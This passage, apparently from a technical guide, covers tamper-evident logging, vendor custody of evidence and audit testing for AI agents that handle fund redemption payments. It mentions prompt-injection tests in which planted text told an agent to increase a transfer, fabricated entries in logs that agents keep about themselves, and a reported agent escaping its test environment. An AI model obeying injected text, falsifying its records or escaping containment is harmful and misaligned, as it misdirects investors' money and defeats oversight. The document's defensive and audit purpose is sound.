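| 3 | 11:15, second approval by Clerk B, token issued | 7c09 | e5d2 |

Suppose someone changes Clerk A to Clerk C in record 2. The recalculated hash is 19be, which doesn't match the stored 7c09. If they store 19be instead, record 3 still refers to 7c09. If they also update record 3 to match, its hash becomes 3f80. The altered chain is then consistent, and only someone who noted e5d2 beforehand can tell that it has changed. Deleting record 2 leaves a gap in the numbering, but deleting record 3 leaves a shorter chain that passes every check unless somebody kept the last hash.

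The gate digitally signs each record, or each new last hash, with a private key, as it does with its tokens. An intruder who can edit the database but doesn't have the key can no longer produce a convincing replacement. Someone who holds the key still can. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that in the recording system NovaFabric, a key custodian can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

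In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey proposed a partial remedy, changing the key with each entry so that someone who steals the current key can't forge earlier entries. According to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), such schemes need careful key management and require entries to be checked in sequence. They also don't protect against an insider who kept a copy of the first key.

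A signature doesn't establish when someone wrote a record, because a computer's clock can be set to any date. For independent evidence of the time, the firm sends the record's hash, but not the record itself, to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement containing the hash and the current time. If a manager writes a missing approval in December, no honest authority will date it to June. However, the timestamp shows only that the record existed by that time. If a clerk writes at 16:00 that a call took place at 10:40, the timestamp confirms that the note existed at 16:00, but not when the call took place.

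Anyone can set up a time-stamping service and sign any time they like, so the reviewer has to decide in advance which authorities to trust. The October 2026 report on NovaFabric by Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels a timestamp "unanchored" if it is intact but comes from an authority the reviewer hasn't approved. The report also discloses that, before a recent release, the software could accept a genuine timestamp that someone had moved to a different hash. Checking important records with a second, independently written tool is safer.

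### Proving one record among a million

With a simple hash chain, a reviewer who wants to check one record against the latest hash has to recalculate every later link. A Merkle tree shortens this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. For four records:

*h*<sub>12</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>), *h*<sub>34</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>4</sub>), root = *H*(*h*<sub>12</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>34</sub>)

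To prove that record 3 is in the log, the firm provides the record with *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>12</sub>. The reviewer calculates *h*<sub>3</sub>, then *h*<sub>34</sub>, then the root, and compares it with the root they already have. The transfer agent can therefore prove to one investor that a record is in the log without showing them anyone else's payments. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A log of one million records needs about 20 hashes, since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

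The method is well established. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees. It can also prove that a newer version of a log differs from an older one only by added entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

Small design choices can still weaken this kind of record. In its older logs, NovaFabric completed an unfinished pair by repeating the last item, so a log containing *a*, *b*, *c* had the same root as one containing *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, new logs use a different construction, and the software now stores the number of entries with every root.

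Keeping a log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with the duty to delete personal data that the firm no longer needs. *aiAuthZ* handles this by hashing a digest of the details into the chain instead of the encrypted details. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted details, keeps the row and adds a record of the erasure, and the chain still verifies. But an account number is short enough for someone to guess by trying every possibility against its digest, so the firm should mix in a random value before computing the digest and later delete that value too.

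### False facts and missing records

All these methods protect what the gate wrote, whether or not it is accurate. If the register supplied the wrong date for the last bank change, the record will contain that date along with a valid hash, signature and timestamp. Only a comparison with another source, such as the form on which the investor requested the change, can reveal the error.

They also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, claims to protect only the integrity of the events that reach it. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over the software's log flagged none of them, because the false log was consistent, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The transfer agent should therefore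 regularly compare the gate's records with the bank's, and leave a copy of the latest hash with someone who can't rewrite the log.

The firm can also make it harder to pay without a record. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) requires the component that carries out actions to send an entry to the recorder and wait for a sealed receipt before it does anything permanent. If no other component has the credentials to act, every payment has an entry that predates it. The payment system adds a second entry when the bank responds, so if the second entry is missing, the outcome is unknown.

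NovaFabric does the opposite by default and lets the agent continue when the recording software fails. That is reasonable for a research assistant whose work nobody will dispute, but in payment processing it would allow money to be sent during an outage without a record of the decision. The transfer agent's recorder should therefore fail closed, like the gate.

Lost records are very hard to replace. Nian and colleagues report a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents generate, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part, but it can't recover the record of an approval. In the main tests, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly, but only 21% to 24% after the researchers stripped out all the agents' identifiers.

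### Replaying the rules

Replay means running the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the rules to check whether the decision is the same. For the hold at 10:02, the reviewer loads version 7 and enters the stored facts: €180,000, bank details changed two days ago, no confirmation, no approvals. The result is again "hold". With the facts from 11:15, when the clerk had confirmed the change and two people had approved, the result is "allow".

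If the replayed and recorded results differ, somebody has altered the facts or the rules, or the gate ran a different version of its software from the one in the record. If they match, the gate applied its rules correctly to the facts it had, but those facts may have been wrong. For example, if the gate used an outdated seven-day total, the replay would repeat the mistake because it uses the same stored total.

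A reviewer learns little about the language model from the same exercise. The model may produce a different instruction from the same email, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model. Even an identical instruction wouldn't show what led to the first one or that it was right. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites a study of financial agents that found no detectable link between the consistency and accuracy of their decisions over thousands of runs. The replay should therefore start from the instruction that the model originally produced, which is in the record.

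NovaFabric can also rerun the agent's program using the model's recorded answers, which helps engineers find faults in the surrounding software. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September 2026 evaluation, none of ten scenarios contacted a live model. However, only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system didn't yet supply the tools' recorded answers. The version described in October supplies them for some kinds of tool, but nobody has repeated the evaluation.

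Replaying a redemption could cause it to be paid again. NovaFabric blocks actions that change other systems unless the operator allows them, but it only reports network connections made during a replay. The transfer agent should therefore replay decisions on a machine that has no signing key and no connection to the bank.

### Three systems and their costs

The three most relevant systems were measured on test workloads, not on live payments. Aegis, the gate that Nian and colleagues use as their evidence, signs its records and chains their hashes, which is the highest level on their four-level scale (no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed). Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, built a prototype on a single machine. NovaFabric is open-source software that its author describes as experimental.

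| System | Speed | What the tests found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Adds a median of 8.3 ms per call, and at most 23.1 ms in 99% of calls | Works with 14 agent frameworks | Identifies the immediate actor, but not everyone who passed the task along |
| *Proof of Execution* (prototype) | Adds about 2.7 ms per execution | Rejected every altered or unauthorised trace, in 10,000 trials of each attack | Assumes that every action reaches the recorder |
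| NovaFabric (experimental) | Checks a log of one million entries in about 1.9 seconds | Rejected all three kinds of tampering tried | Captured about 65% of the evidence that the test scenarios called for |

The speeds aren't comparable, because the Aegis figure includes scanning each call for signs of risk, and Nian and colleagues don't state how much of it comes from signing. In Rhodes and Kang's tests, 2.7 milliseconds added 65.9% to the time for a task that took 4.1 milliseconds, but 4.4% for a batch of 50 that took 61.2 milliseconds. As they point out, their perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the checks reject the tested attacks by design and the tests included no stolen keys.

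NovaFabric's 65% is an average over ten scenarios. It recorded every model call and every expected call through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, but it doesn't yet record some other kinds of event. The original target of checking a million entries in under 0.2 seconds was withdrawn because the full check has to recalculate the root from every entry, but a transfer agent can run that check overnight.

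Hashing itself takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, but one processor core still recorded about 44,600 events a second. At that rate, a transfer agent with 10,000 instructions a day and eight entries for each would need less than two seconds of processing a day.

Storage is a larger item, though still modest. Rhodes and Kang compressed an eight-event record to about 1.1 KB, so 10,000 instructions a day would take roughly 14 GB over five years of working days. That figure excludes inputs, such as emails and answers from other systems, which they expect to take ten to a hundred times as much space for agents that read long documents. The transfer agent would then need about 140 GB to 1.4 TB, most of it for letters and forms that it probably has to keep anyway.

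## Keeping the evidence outside the vendor

The transfer agent can be unable to get the record of the €180,000 redemption when the investor complains, even if its hashes, signatures and timestamps are valid. If a firm buys the AI agent and its workflow as one cloud service, the log usually sits in the vendor's database. Marketing rarely makes clear what the customer can do with that log. TMF Group and DwellFi promise in their announcement on EIN Presswire that all workflows are "fully auditable", which could mean that TMF keeps the logs or that DwellFi shows them on request.

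A firm can find out how much its evidence depends on the vendor by asking who wrote the record, who can alter it, who holds the keys that sign and encrypt it, and who can read it without the vendor's software.

### When the vendor has the only copy

Suppose an investor requests €18,000 by letter, the firm pays €81,000 and nobody can recover the difference. The firm blames the AI agent, while the vendor claims that a clerk changed the amount before approval. The vendor's software wrote the log, the vendor's administrators can edit it, and the vendor holds the signing key. The log may be accurate, but the firm can't confirm that, and the vendor might owe €63,000 if the log showed an error by the agent. The vendor would have just as much reason to doubt a log that only the firm controlled.

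Each side therefore needs a record that the other has signed. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the party that receives an AI agent's action attests to it. In this dispute, the firm's gateway could have signed a receipt for the amount that arrived, before any clerk saw it, and sent the vendor a copy.

If the vendor goes bankrupt, the evidence can disappear without any tampering. The insolvency administrator stops paying for cloud storage, the cloud provider closes the account, and the log is lost along with its encryption keys. A transfer agent with last month's backup may be unable to decrypt it, or may need the vendor's software to display it. A transfer agent replacing a solvent vendor has more time, but the new vendor's product probably can't read the old log either.

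An ordinary software update can also weaken the evidence. For example, the "approved by" field might list only people until an update adds the AI agent that prepared the instruction. Every record is still genuine, but the firm's monthly check for two approvers now counts the agent as one of them and can pass an instruction that only one person approved. In another update, the vendor might cut the retention period from five years to one and mention it only in the release notes.

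In the last situation, a supervisor asks, two years after the contract ended, for every redemption the firm paid within 30 days of a change of bank details. The firm no longer has a login, and the vendor deleted the log 90 days after the contract ended, as the data protection terms required. The firm still has to answer for the payments. Devin argues that reconstructing evidence after a challenge generally costs more than preserving it, and that the firm must do so "at a time and on terms it does not control".

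A vendor's security certificate may show that the vendor runs its system well, but it doesn't show why the firm relied on a particular output. Devin therefore wants firms themselves to hold the evidence for important decisions.

### Five ways to keep the evidence

The simplest remedy is for the firm to download the vendor's log every night, hash the file and store the file and its hash. If the vendor later changes an entry, its log will no longer match the firm's copy. But the vendor could change an entry before the download, and the log contains only the events that the vendor's software recorded. If the firm downloads the log monthly, the vendor has up to 31 days to change an entry unnoticed, and many investors will have complained about a missing payment by then.

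A firm that keeps decision records at its own gateway doesn't have to wait for the vendor to export them. But the gateway can't record which page of a letter the agent read, or what the approver saw if the approval screen is part of the vendor's product. Only the firm controls this log, so the vendor may also suspect the firm of editing the entries.

The two parties can reduce such suspicion by writing every event to two stores at once, one under each party's control. If either party edits its copy, comparing the two will reveal the difference, though not which copy is right. Numbering the events helps distinguish an edit from a lost message. But if the vendor's software writes both copies, a false entry will appear in both.

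A store may also report success while an entry is still in temporary memory, where a power cut would erase it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies a system that records AI policy decisions and treats durability as an explicit property of each request. The transfer agent's recorder should likewise confirm an entry only once it is on disk.

Write-once storage blocks any change or deletion until a date set in advance. The firm should open the account in its own name, because a vendor that owns the account can stop paying for it. The firm should also check who can lift the lock, since some services let certain administrators do so. Storing five years of records and inputs, estimated earlier at no more than 1.4 TB, would cost at most €28 a month at an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte.

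The fifth arrangement is to send a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the log to an independent timestamp or transparency service. The service never receives the records themselves, and one hash can cover a whole day's records. If the firm loses the records, it can't recover them from the hash.

| Arrangement | What it proves | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic export | What the vendor's log contained at the time of export | Setting up the download and repairing it when the format changes | Earlier changes, and events the vendor never logged |
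| Recording at the firm's gateway | What reached the gateway and how the gate responded | Building and running the gateway | Events inside the vendor's product, and edits by the firm's own staff |
| Writing to two stores | That neither party has changed its copy alone | A second connection and regular comparisons | False entries in both copies, and disputes over which copy is right |
| Write-once storage in the firm's account | That nobody has changed or deleted an entry since it was stored | Storage, and care in setting the dates | False entries, and closure of the account |
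| Fingerprints with an outside service | That the log existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since | A small fee, and keeping the proofs usable for years | Loss of the log, and records the firm never included |

The hypothetical firm could combine several of these. Its gateway would write decision records to write-once storage and send one fingerprint a day to an outside service. The vendor's nightly export would add details that the gateway can't record, such as which documents the agent opened. A small firm without a gateway could start with the export, the write-once account and the fingerprint. It might miss an entry that the vendor changed before the export, but comparing the log with bank statements would reveal a payment that the log left out.

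### Registering fingerprints under SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has designed an architecture for such transparency services as part of its work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* became a proposed standard in June 2026. In the last draft before publication, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) compared registration to notarisation.

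A transfer agent could use such a service like this:

1. At the end of each day, the gate signs a statement that names the firm and the log and contains the hash of that day's log.
2. The transparency service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, which it has to make available to everyone who relies on the service.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt.
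4. The firm stores the receipt with its own log. Anyone who trusts the service's public key can later verify the receipt without contacting the service.

An ordinary timestamp also fixes the date, but an outsider sees only the timestamps that the firm chooses to show. The firm could have two versions of its log for 14 November timestamped and, a year later, present whichever is more convenient. If it had registered both with a transparency service, an auditor with access to the service could find the version it didn't present.

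The IETF architecture acknowledges that registering a statement doesn't make it true and that a firm can register some statements while withholding others. The transfer agent can make omissions easier to spot by registering a numbered statement every day, even when it has made no payments. It would then have to explain any missing number. Numbering the statements won't reveal a payment that the gate left out of the day's log.

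The service can also fail. If someone steals its signing key, the service may return to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. The standard does not specify how to revoke the old key. For important logs, a firm could register the same statement with two services.

A local system can provide signatures and linked records without outside scrutiny. The system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, for example, has no public service or independent witness, and the paper presents it as a local evidence mechanism.

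SCITT is still young, and its first use is tracking software components, not payments. In November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that the standard software interface to these services was still awaiting publication. The page also listed 39 related drafts, many about AI agents' actions, refusals and authorisations. None had become a standard, and a notice of discontinuation had replaced the draft on agent payments in August. Internet drafts expire within six months, so a firm shouldn't write one into a five-year contract as if it were settled. It can instead use the published architecture and define the contents of its own decision records.

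### Checking a log on the vendor's machine

Hardware attestation lets a customer verify which software is writing a log on a computer that somebody else controls. Some processors can run a virtual machine whose memory the computer's operator can't read or change. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the initial software and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The customer compares the hash with that of an approved version. If they match, the customer knows the approved version was loaded on genuine hardware.

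*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in Omega, a system for running AI agents on cloud computers. Omega's evidence covers the platform, the model, the agent's code, the rules, the input and the result. The customer includes a random number in each request, so the operator cannot answer with an old report.

In Omega, software that the AI agent can't alter logs calls to the model and outside tools, the results of policy checks, and the agent's start and end. Each stored entry contains the next value of a protected counter, so the operator can't replace the log with an older copy without detection. Customers receive the relevant part of the log with each result, so a transfer agent could save it immediately.

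Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, averaged over 100 runs. Input and output added about 0.2 seconds. A system can reuse many of these results, so attestation doesn't have to take the full 25.7 seconds for every redemption. Checking an action against the rules took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a typical model call takes.

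The researchers also planted malicious instructions in the material that an agent read. Depending on the type of attack, 90% to 100% succeeded without Omega's rules, and none succeeded with them. In one type, the planted text told the agent to increase the amount of a money transfer. Omega stopped this by asking the user to confirm the transfer, so the protection depended on the user noticing the wrong amount.

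Bodea and colleagues tested their prototype without the hardware separation between the agents and the software that supervises them, which is an important part of the design, and without the verified start-up process. They estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but this doesn't show that the complete system is secure. They also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. This exclusion matters because the firm doesn't want to have to trust the operator, who may have physical access to the machine.

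A matching hash is of little use if nobody has examined the software behind it, so the transfer agent, or an auditor it trusts, would have to review the logging code and approve each new version. The method also works best when the model runs on the attested machine. If the vendor's agent calls another company's model, the log can show what the agent sent and received, but that company would need to provide its own attestation to prove which model answered.

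Attestation doesn't keep the log available either. A vendor with perfectly attested software can still go bankrupt, so the firm needs its own copy.

### What the vendor won't hand over

A transfer agent can rarely obtain a commercial model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so it usually can't run the model again after the vendor withdraws it. Vendors may also hide the model's full reasoning or show only a summary. In its June draft, the FSB reported that financial institutions often have limited information about vendors' training data, model details, and use of customers' data.

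The missing reasoning may not match how the model reached its proposal, so losing it matters less than it seems. In a dispute about the €81,000 payment, the letter, the agent's original instruction and the clerk's changes are far better evidence.

Because the firm can't recover a retired model, it should keep evidence of how the model performed. Before a new version goes live, staff run it on 200 old cases with known answers and save the inputs, the outputs and the exact version number. If the version misread three of the 200 amounts, the firm can still show that 1.5% error rate two years later. This record helps establish whether the firm had good reason to use that version, though it won't explain the error in the disputed payment. The firm should also keep its prompts, the model's settings, the vendor's notices and the published description of the model.

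According to the FSB draft, such descriptions, often called model cards, may explain how the vendor built a model without explaining how a financial firm can integrate it safely. When a vendor can't provide enough information, the draft suggests testing the product further, using it first for low-risk work, increasing human oversight, or obtaining warranties and indemnities. If none of these reduces the risk enough, the firm may decide not to use the product. Even if an indemnity covers the €63,000 loss, the supervisor still won't have the missing record.

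### What the law says about records and outsourcing

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, investment firms, insurers and most fund managers, among others. It doesn't list fund administrators or transfer agents as such, so a specialised administrator may fall outside it even though a bank doing the same work is covered. Fund managers may still pass DORA's terms on to their administrators by contract. This is most likely when the service includes technology, such as an investor portal, but it can be hard to tell administration from a technology service.

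Under Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial firm that uses technology vendors remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and have a tested exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. Article 29 requires firms to consider concentration and subcontracting risks before they sign a contract. For critical or important functions, they must also consider how insolvency law would affect the recovery of their data if the vendor went bankrupt.

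Article 30 requires the contract to provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format if the vendor fails or the contract ends. For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the firm and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. A vendor might argue that the log produced by its software isn't the customer's data, so the contract should name the log explicitly.

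A firm that acts as a fund administrator in Luxembourg is subject to the CSSF's Circular 22/811, issued in May 2022, even if it falls outside DORA. The circular regulates fund administrators' authorisation and organisation, including how they delegate tasks, and treats keeping the register of investors as one of the three administrative functions. The CSSF has a separate circular on outsourcing, 22/806. Circular 22/811 doesn't prescribe a log format for AI agents, so the firm has to decide which records it needs to show that it controls the work.

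In the United States, SEC Rule 17ad-7 sets how long registered transfer agents must keep their records. It permits electronic storage if the system protects the records and can detect attempts to alter or remove them. When an outside company keeps the records, the transfer agent needs a written agreement that lets the regulator examine them and obtain copies. The rule applies to a list of traditional records, so it doesn't clearly cover an AI agent's prompt or rationale. The overhaul the SEC proposed in September 2026 may change these provisions.

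US brokers follow a different rule, 17a-4, which used to require write-once storage for electronic records. Since 2023 they have been able to choose a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must show changes and deletions, when they happened and, where applicable, who made them, and allow the broker to recreate the original record. A transfer agent that isn't also a broker doesn't have to follow this rule, but it could use these audit-trail requirements as a specification for its vendor.

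The EU AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under their own control, and most ordinary investor servicing is not high-risk. The Act may therefore require a transfer agent to keep few logs if its vendor holds them all.

Six months would be too short for most purposes anyway. EU money-laundering law generally requires firms to keep customer documents and transaction records for five years after the relationship ends. If an investor redeems in 2026 and closes the account in 2028, the firm needs the transaction record until 2033. By then, the vendor may have changed its log format several times.

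The FSB's voluntary guidance addresses the problem more directly than most of these laws. The twelfth practice in the June draft, on AI from outside companies, calls for contracts that give firms access, audit and information rights and provide for business continuity, access to data and termination. Firms can use independent auditors or share the cost of an audit with other customers. For important uses, they should have an exit strategy, such as another vendor or a way to do the work by hand. The draft also describes banks that check vendors' release notes for unapproved AI features and require notice of changes.

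### Terms to put in the contract

The following terms would address the four situations at the start of this section. The numbers are suggestions.

- The firm may copy, keep and use all log entries about its instructions, including failed attempts. The vendor delivers each entry within a minute.
- The format is documented, and the firm can read it without the vendor's software. The firm holds its own copy of any decryption key.
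- The vendor gives 90 days' notice before it changes the log format, the retention period or the model. For urgent security changes, it gives notice as soon as it can.
- Each entry identifies the exact versions of the model, the prompt and the vendor's software.
- If either side announces a dispute, the vendor preserves the relevant records and lists everyone who had permission to change them.
- The firm, its auditors and its supervisors have access during the contract and for an agreed period afterwards.
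- When the contract ends, the vendor deletes its copy only after the firm has confirmed in writing that its own copy is complete and readable.
- The vendor obtains matching terms from its subcontractors, including the model provider where possible.
- The vendor helps the firm rehearse an exit once a year.

A large bank may get all of this, but a small transfer agent will often have to accept the vendor's standard contract. In that case, the agent should prioritize the continuous copy in a readable format, because it can use that copy even if the vendor stops cooperating, while an audit right is much less useful once the vendor has gone bankrupt.

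### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

The GDPR lets firms keep personal data only as long as they need it, and gives individuals a right to erasure. This right doesn't apply while the law requires the firm to keep the data or the firm needs it for legal claims, so an investor can't have last month's redemption record erased simply by asking. The same record will be harder to handle in 2033, when the firm no longer has a reason to keep the investor's name and account number but still wants to prove that nobody has tampered with the rest of the log.

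The firm can prepare for this by storing the personal details separately and leaving only a hash in the permanent log, with the random value mentioned earlier mixed in to prevent guessing:

*c* = SHA-256(*s* ‖ *d*)

Here *d* stands for the details and *s* for the random value, often called a salt. In many systems the salt is public, but here the firm has to keep it secret and store it separately from the log.

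The firm encrypts the details and the salts with a separate key for each investor. When the retention period ends, it destroys that key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups and write-once storage. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can check a guess against it without the salt.

Destroying an investor's key erases their data only if no copy of the key survives, whether in a backup of the key store, on an old server or with the vendor. The firm also has to keep names out of fields that it doesn't encrypt. For example, somebody might extend a reason code to "held at Mrs Keller's request". One key for all investors would be simpler to manage, but the firm couldn't destroy that key until it was entitled to erase everyone's data.

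Expiry dates for write-once locks need similar care, because a firm can usually extend a strict lock but not shorten it. At the time of a payment, the firm doesn't know when the investor will leave, so it could lock the record for five years and then extend the lock each year while the relationship continues. If it locked everything for 30 years to be safe, it would probably keep some data unlawfully unless it could destroy the encryption keys.

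Destroying a key may not count as erasure under the GDPR. In 2018 the French data protection authority, CNIL, accepted that such methods can come close to erasure on a blockchain, but it didn't treat them as automatically equivalent. The encrypted text may also become readable later if someone finds a weakness in the cipher. If the firm can delete the encrypted text as well as the key, it should delete both.

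Even if nobody can reverse the remaining hash, a log entry that also contains an exact time and an instruction number may still identify an investor when someone compares it with a bank statement. The firm can reduce this risk by storing the time and instruction number with the other erasable details, leaving only the hash and its position in the permanent log.

Hashes may not be personal data for an outside timestamp service, even if they are for the firm. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-413/23 P that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the person. A service that receives one hash a day, covering thousands of payments, has almost no chance of identifying anyone. The firm can't rely on the same argument while it holds the keys, because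 it can still connect each hash to an investor.

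## Testing the boundary and keeping it working

An internal auditor, a fund board or a client needs to see the system reject instructions it should reject, and to know whether anything reached the register or the bank by another route, because a design document can't show whether the boundary works in practice. They also have to repeat these checks, because the firm's staff, its software and the vendor's model all change.

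### Tests before launch

Acceptance tests cover the whole chain, from a submitted instruction to a test account at the bank, because testing the rules alone, as the firm does before each release, doesn't show whether the payment system follows the gate's decisions. Someone who didn't build the gate should write down the expected results beforehand, so that nobody can decide later that a surprising outcome was intended.

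| Test class | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Valid instruction with all approvals | The payment goes out once |
| One approval missing | The gate holds the instruction and issues no token |
| Approver's authority ended yesterday | The gate doesn't count the approval |
| Token older than its ten minutes | The payment system refuses it |
| Token already used | The first payment goes out, the second doesn't |
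| Recipient or payment route changed after approval | The payment system finds that the hashes differ and refuses |
| Register or sanctions list unavailable | The gate holds every instruction that depends on it |
| Instruction with no token | The payment system and the register both refuse |

The first row checks that legitimate payments still go out, since a gate that refused everything would stop every wrong payment but be useless. For each test, the tester checks the receiving system as well as the gate's log. If the log records a hold but the test account was debited, the test has failed.

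The tester should run each class on every route that can change the register or move money, including batch files and the bank's portal. The tester can type the instructions, so this doesn't require a language model. Gong and colleagues also used fixed instructions, but they didn't separately test how a firm registers an agent, withdraws its rights, protects its keys or works by hand during an outage. A transfer agent should test these too.

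Tests that include a live agent should run on a separate copy of the systems that has no connection to the real bank. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The auditor also needs to know what the agent could do, even if it has never done it. In the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe, access reviews found that the agents' logins had far more permissions than any task required. There was no misuse, but nobody could justify the extra permissions. An auditor can get a list of the agent's permissions from the register and the bank, then use the agent's login to try a harmless change to a test investor's address, which the register should reject.

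The auditor should also compare the list of approvers with the payroll. The FSB draft describes a scenario from a British industry group in which a criminal uses AI to get around a firm's controls and create staff accounts. Two invented employees could then satisfy the two-approval rule.

### Starting from what happened

Passing these tests shows that the known routes work. To check for unknown routes, the auditor takes each change in the register and looks for its authorisation. If the register lists 12,460 changes in November and the gate's records contain only 12,457 authorisations, at least three changes took another route, and the firm has to explain them.

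The firm can't detect these changes from the gate's log, however well it protects the log. Guda and colleagues prove that their check of a case's records identifies every breach of their five control rules, but they assume, among other things, that every tool call passes through the gate.

The list of changes should therefore come from the register's own database log, and someone who can't alter the gate or the register should extract it. Comparing a copy of the register from 1 November with one from 30 November is a useful second check but isn't enough on its own. If a thief changed an investor's bank details on the 5th and changed them back on the 9th, the two copies would match, even though a payment on the 7th would have gone to the thief.

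Comparing the total number of changes with the total number of authorisations isn't enough. Five unauthorised changes and two authorised ones that never took effect would leave a difference of three, the same as three unauthorised changes alone. The auditor has to match each change to its instruction number and decide beforehand what counts as one change, since a single redemption may alter several fields. Some differences are only a matter of timing, such as a token that the gate issued before midnight and the register used just after.

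In this example, every authorisation has a matching change, and three changes are left over. For each, the auditor looks up the login, the computer and the time, then searches the emergency forms, IT requests and batch files from that hour.

| What the database log contains | What the auditor finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk's login, at 18:20 during an outage | A form with two signatures from that afternoon, which nobody entered in the decision records | Authorised manual entry, recorded late |
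| A maintenance login, at 02:00 on 30 November | An IT request for a script that merged two duplicate accounts | Batch correction. IT approved the script, but nobody in operations approved its effect on the register |
| The adapter's login, used from a different server | New bank details for an investor, with no form, request or phone call | Bypass, and a possible fraud |

The auditor shouldn't accept a plausible explanation from the person who made the change without a document from before the change or independent confirmation from a colleague. The second change also needs a lasting fix, because the script will bypass the gate again next month unless somebody routes it through.

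The auditor can test payments the same way, by matching every debit on every bank account, including accounts the AI agent supposedly can't reach, to a payment authorisation. It is better to get the statements directly from the bank than from the transfer agent's staff. Amendments to US auditing standards, set out in the Federal Register (2024), specify auditors' responsibility to evaluate the reliability of outside information that they receive electronically through the company being audited. The amendments also cover how auditors investigate the items that a detailed test singles out.

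To test refusals, the auditor starts with all the applications received, because a refusal may leave no trace in the register or at the bank. If an AI rejects an applicant by itself, the application may be the only evidence. The auditor checks that each application was accepted, was refused with the required human involvement, or is still waiting.

Software can compare payments every day and changes to the register every night. If the firm waits until the end of the month to run these checks, a thief may have had four weeks to move the money on.

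### What a sample can prove

A computer can match 12,460 changes quickly, but judging whether an approver decided well takes a person's time. The auditor therefore draws a random sample of sign-offs and has an experienced colleague decide each case again without seeing the first decision.

If the colleague finds no failures in *n* cases, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

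*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

At this rate, a sample of *n* cases would contain no failures only 5% of the time.

| Cases with no failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A team that approves 400 instructions a day could still be wrongly approving nearly four of them, even if a sample of 300 contains no failures. If the sample contains one failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

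An auditor also learns little about rare cases from a sample of all sign-offs. If 2% of sign-offs concern changes of bank details, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Six cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%, so the auditor should sample these changes separately. The calculation also assumes that the colleague recognises a bad decision. Planted errors avoid that problem because the firm already knows the right answer.

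Random sampling is much less useful for testing a deterministic gate. Three hundred ordinary redemptions mostly test the same few lines of code and may never trigger the rule for blocked accounts. A tester learns more by running one test on each side of every limit, on every route. Faults that depend on timing are an exception. A test with two simultaneous payments may pass by luck, so the tester should run it many times.

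Sampling is weakest at detecting changes that bypass the gate. A random sample of 300 from November's 12,460 register changes would have had a 7% chance of including any of the three unmatched changes. A sample from the gate's log would have missed all three, because they weren't in the log.

### Figures to watch

Between audits, a few figures can show that something has changed, but they rarely show what. Before seeing the results, the firm should set the level that triggers an investigation. The FSB draft generally favors setting such thresholds in advance but notes that this is harder for AI agents.

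| Figure | Pattern | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Holds, by reason code | Sudden fall | Better proposals, or a rule that no longer gets correct facts |
| Holds, by reason code | Sudden rise | More fraud attempts, a new form from a large distributor, or a rule that is stricter than intended |
| Overrides, where a reviewer changes or refuses the AI's proposal | Almost none | Accurate AI, or reviewers who approve everything |
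| Overrides | One reviewer has far more than the others | Harder cases, better knowledge or a misunderstanding |
| Emergency changes | More each month | An unreliable gate, or staff who find the emergency route easier |
| Age of the queue | A few very old cases | Nobody is responsible for them, or an approver has no deputy |
| Unexplained changes | Any at all | A missing form, an unknown route or an intrusion |
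| Investors' records read per task | Steady rise | An agent that looks at more than its task requires |

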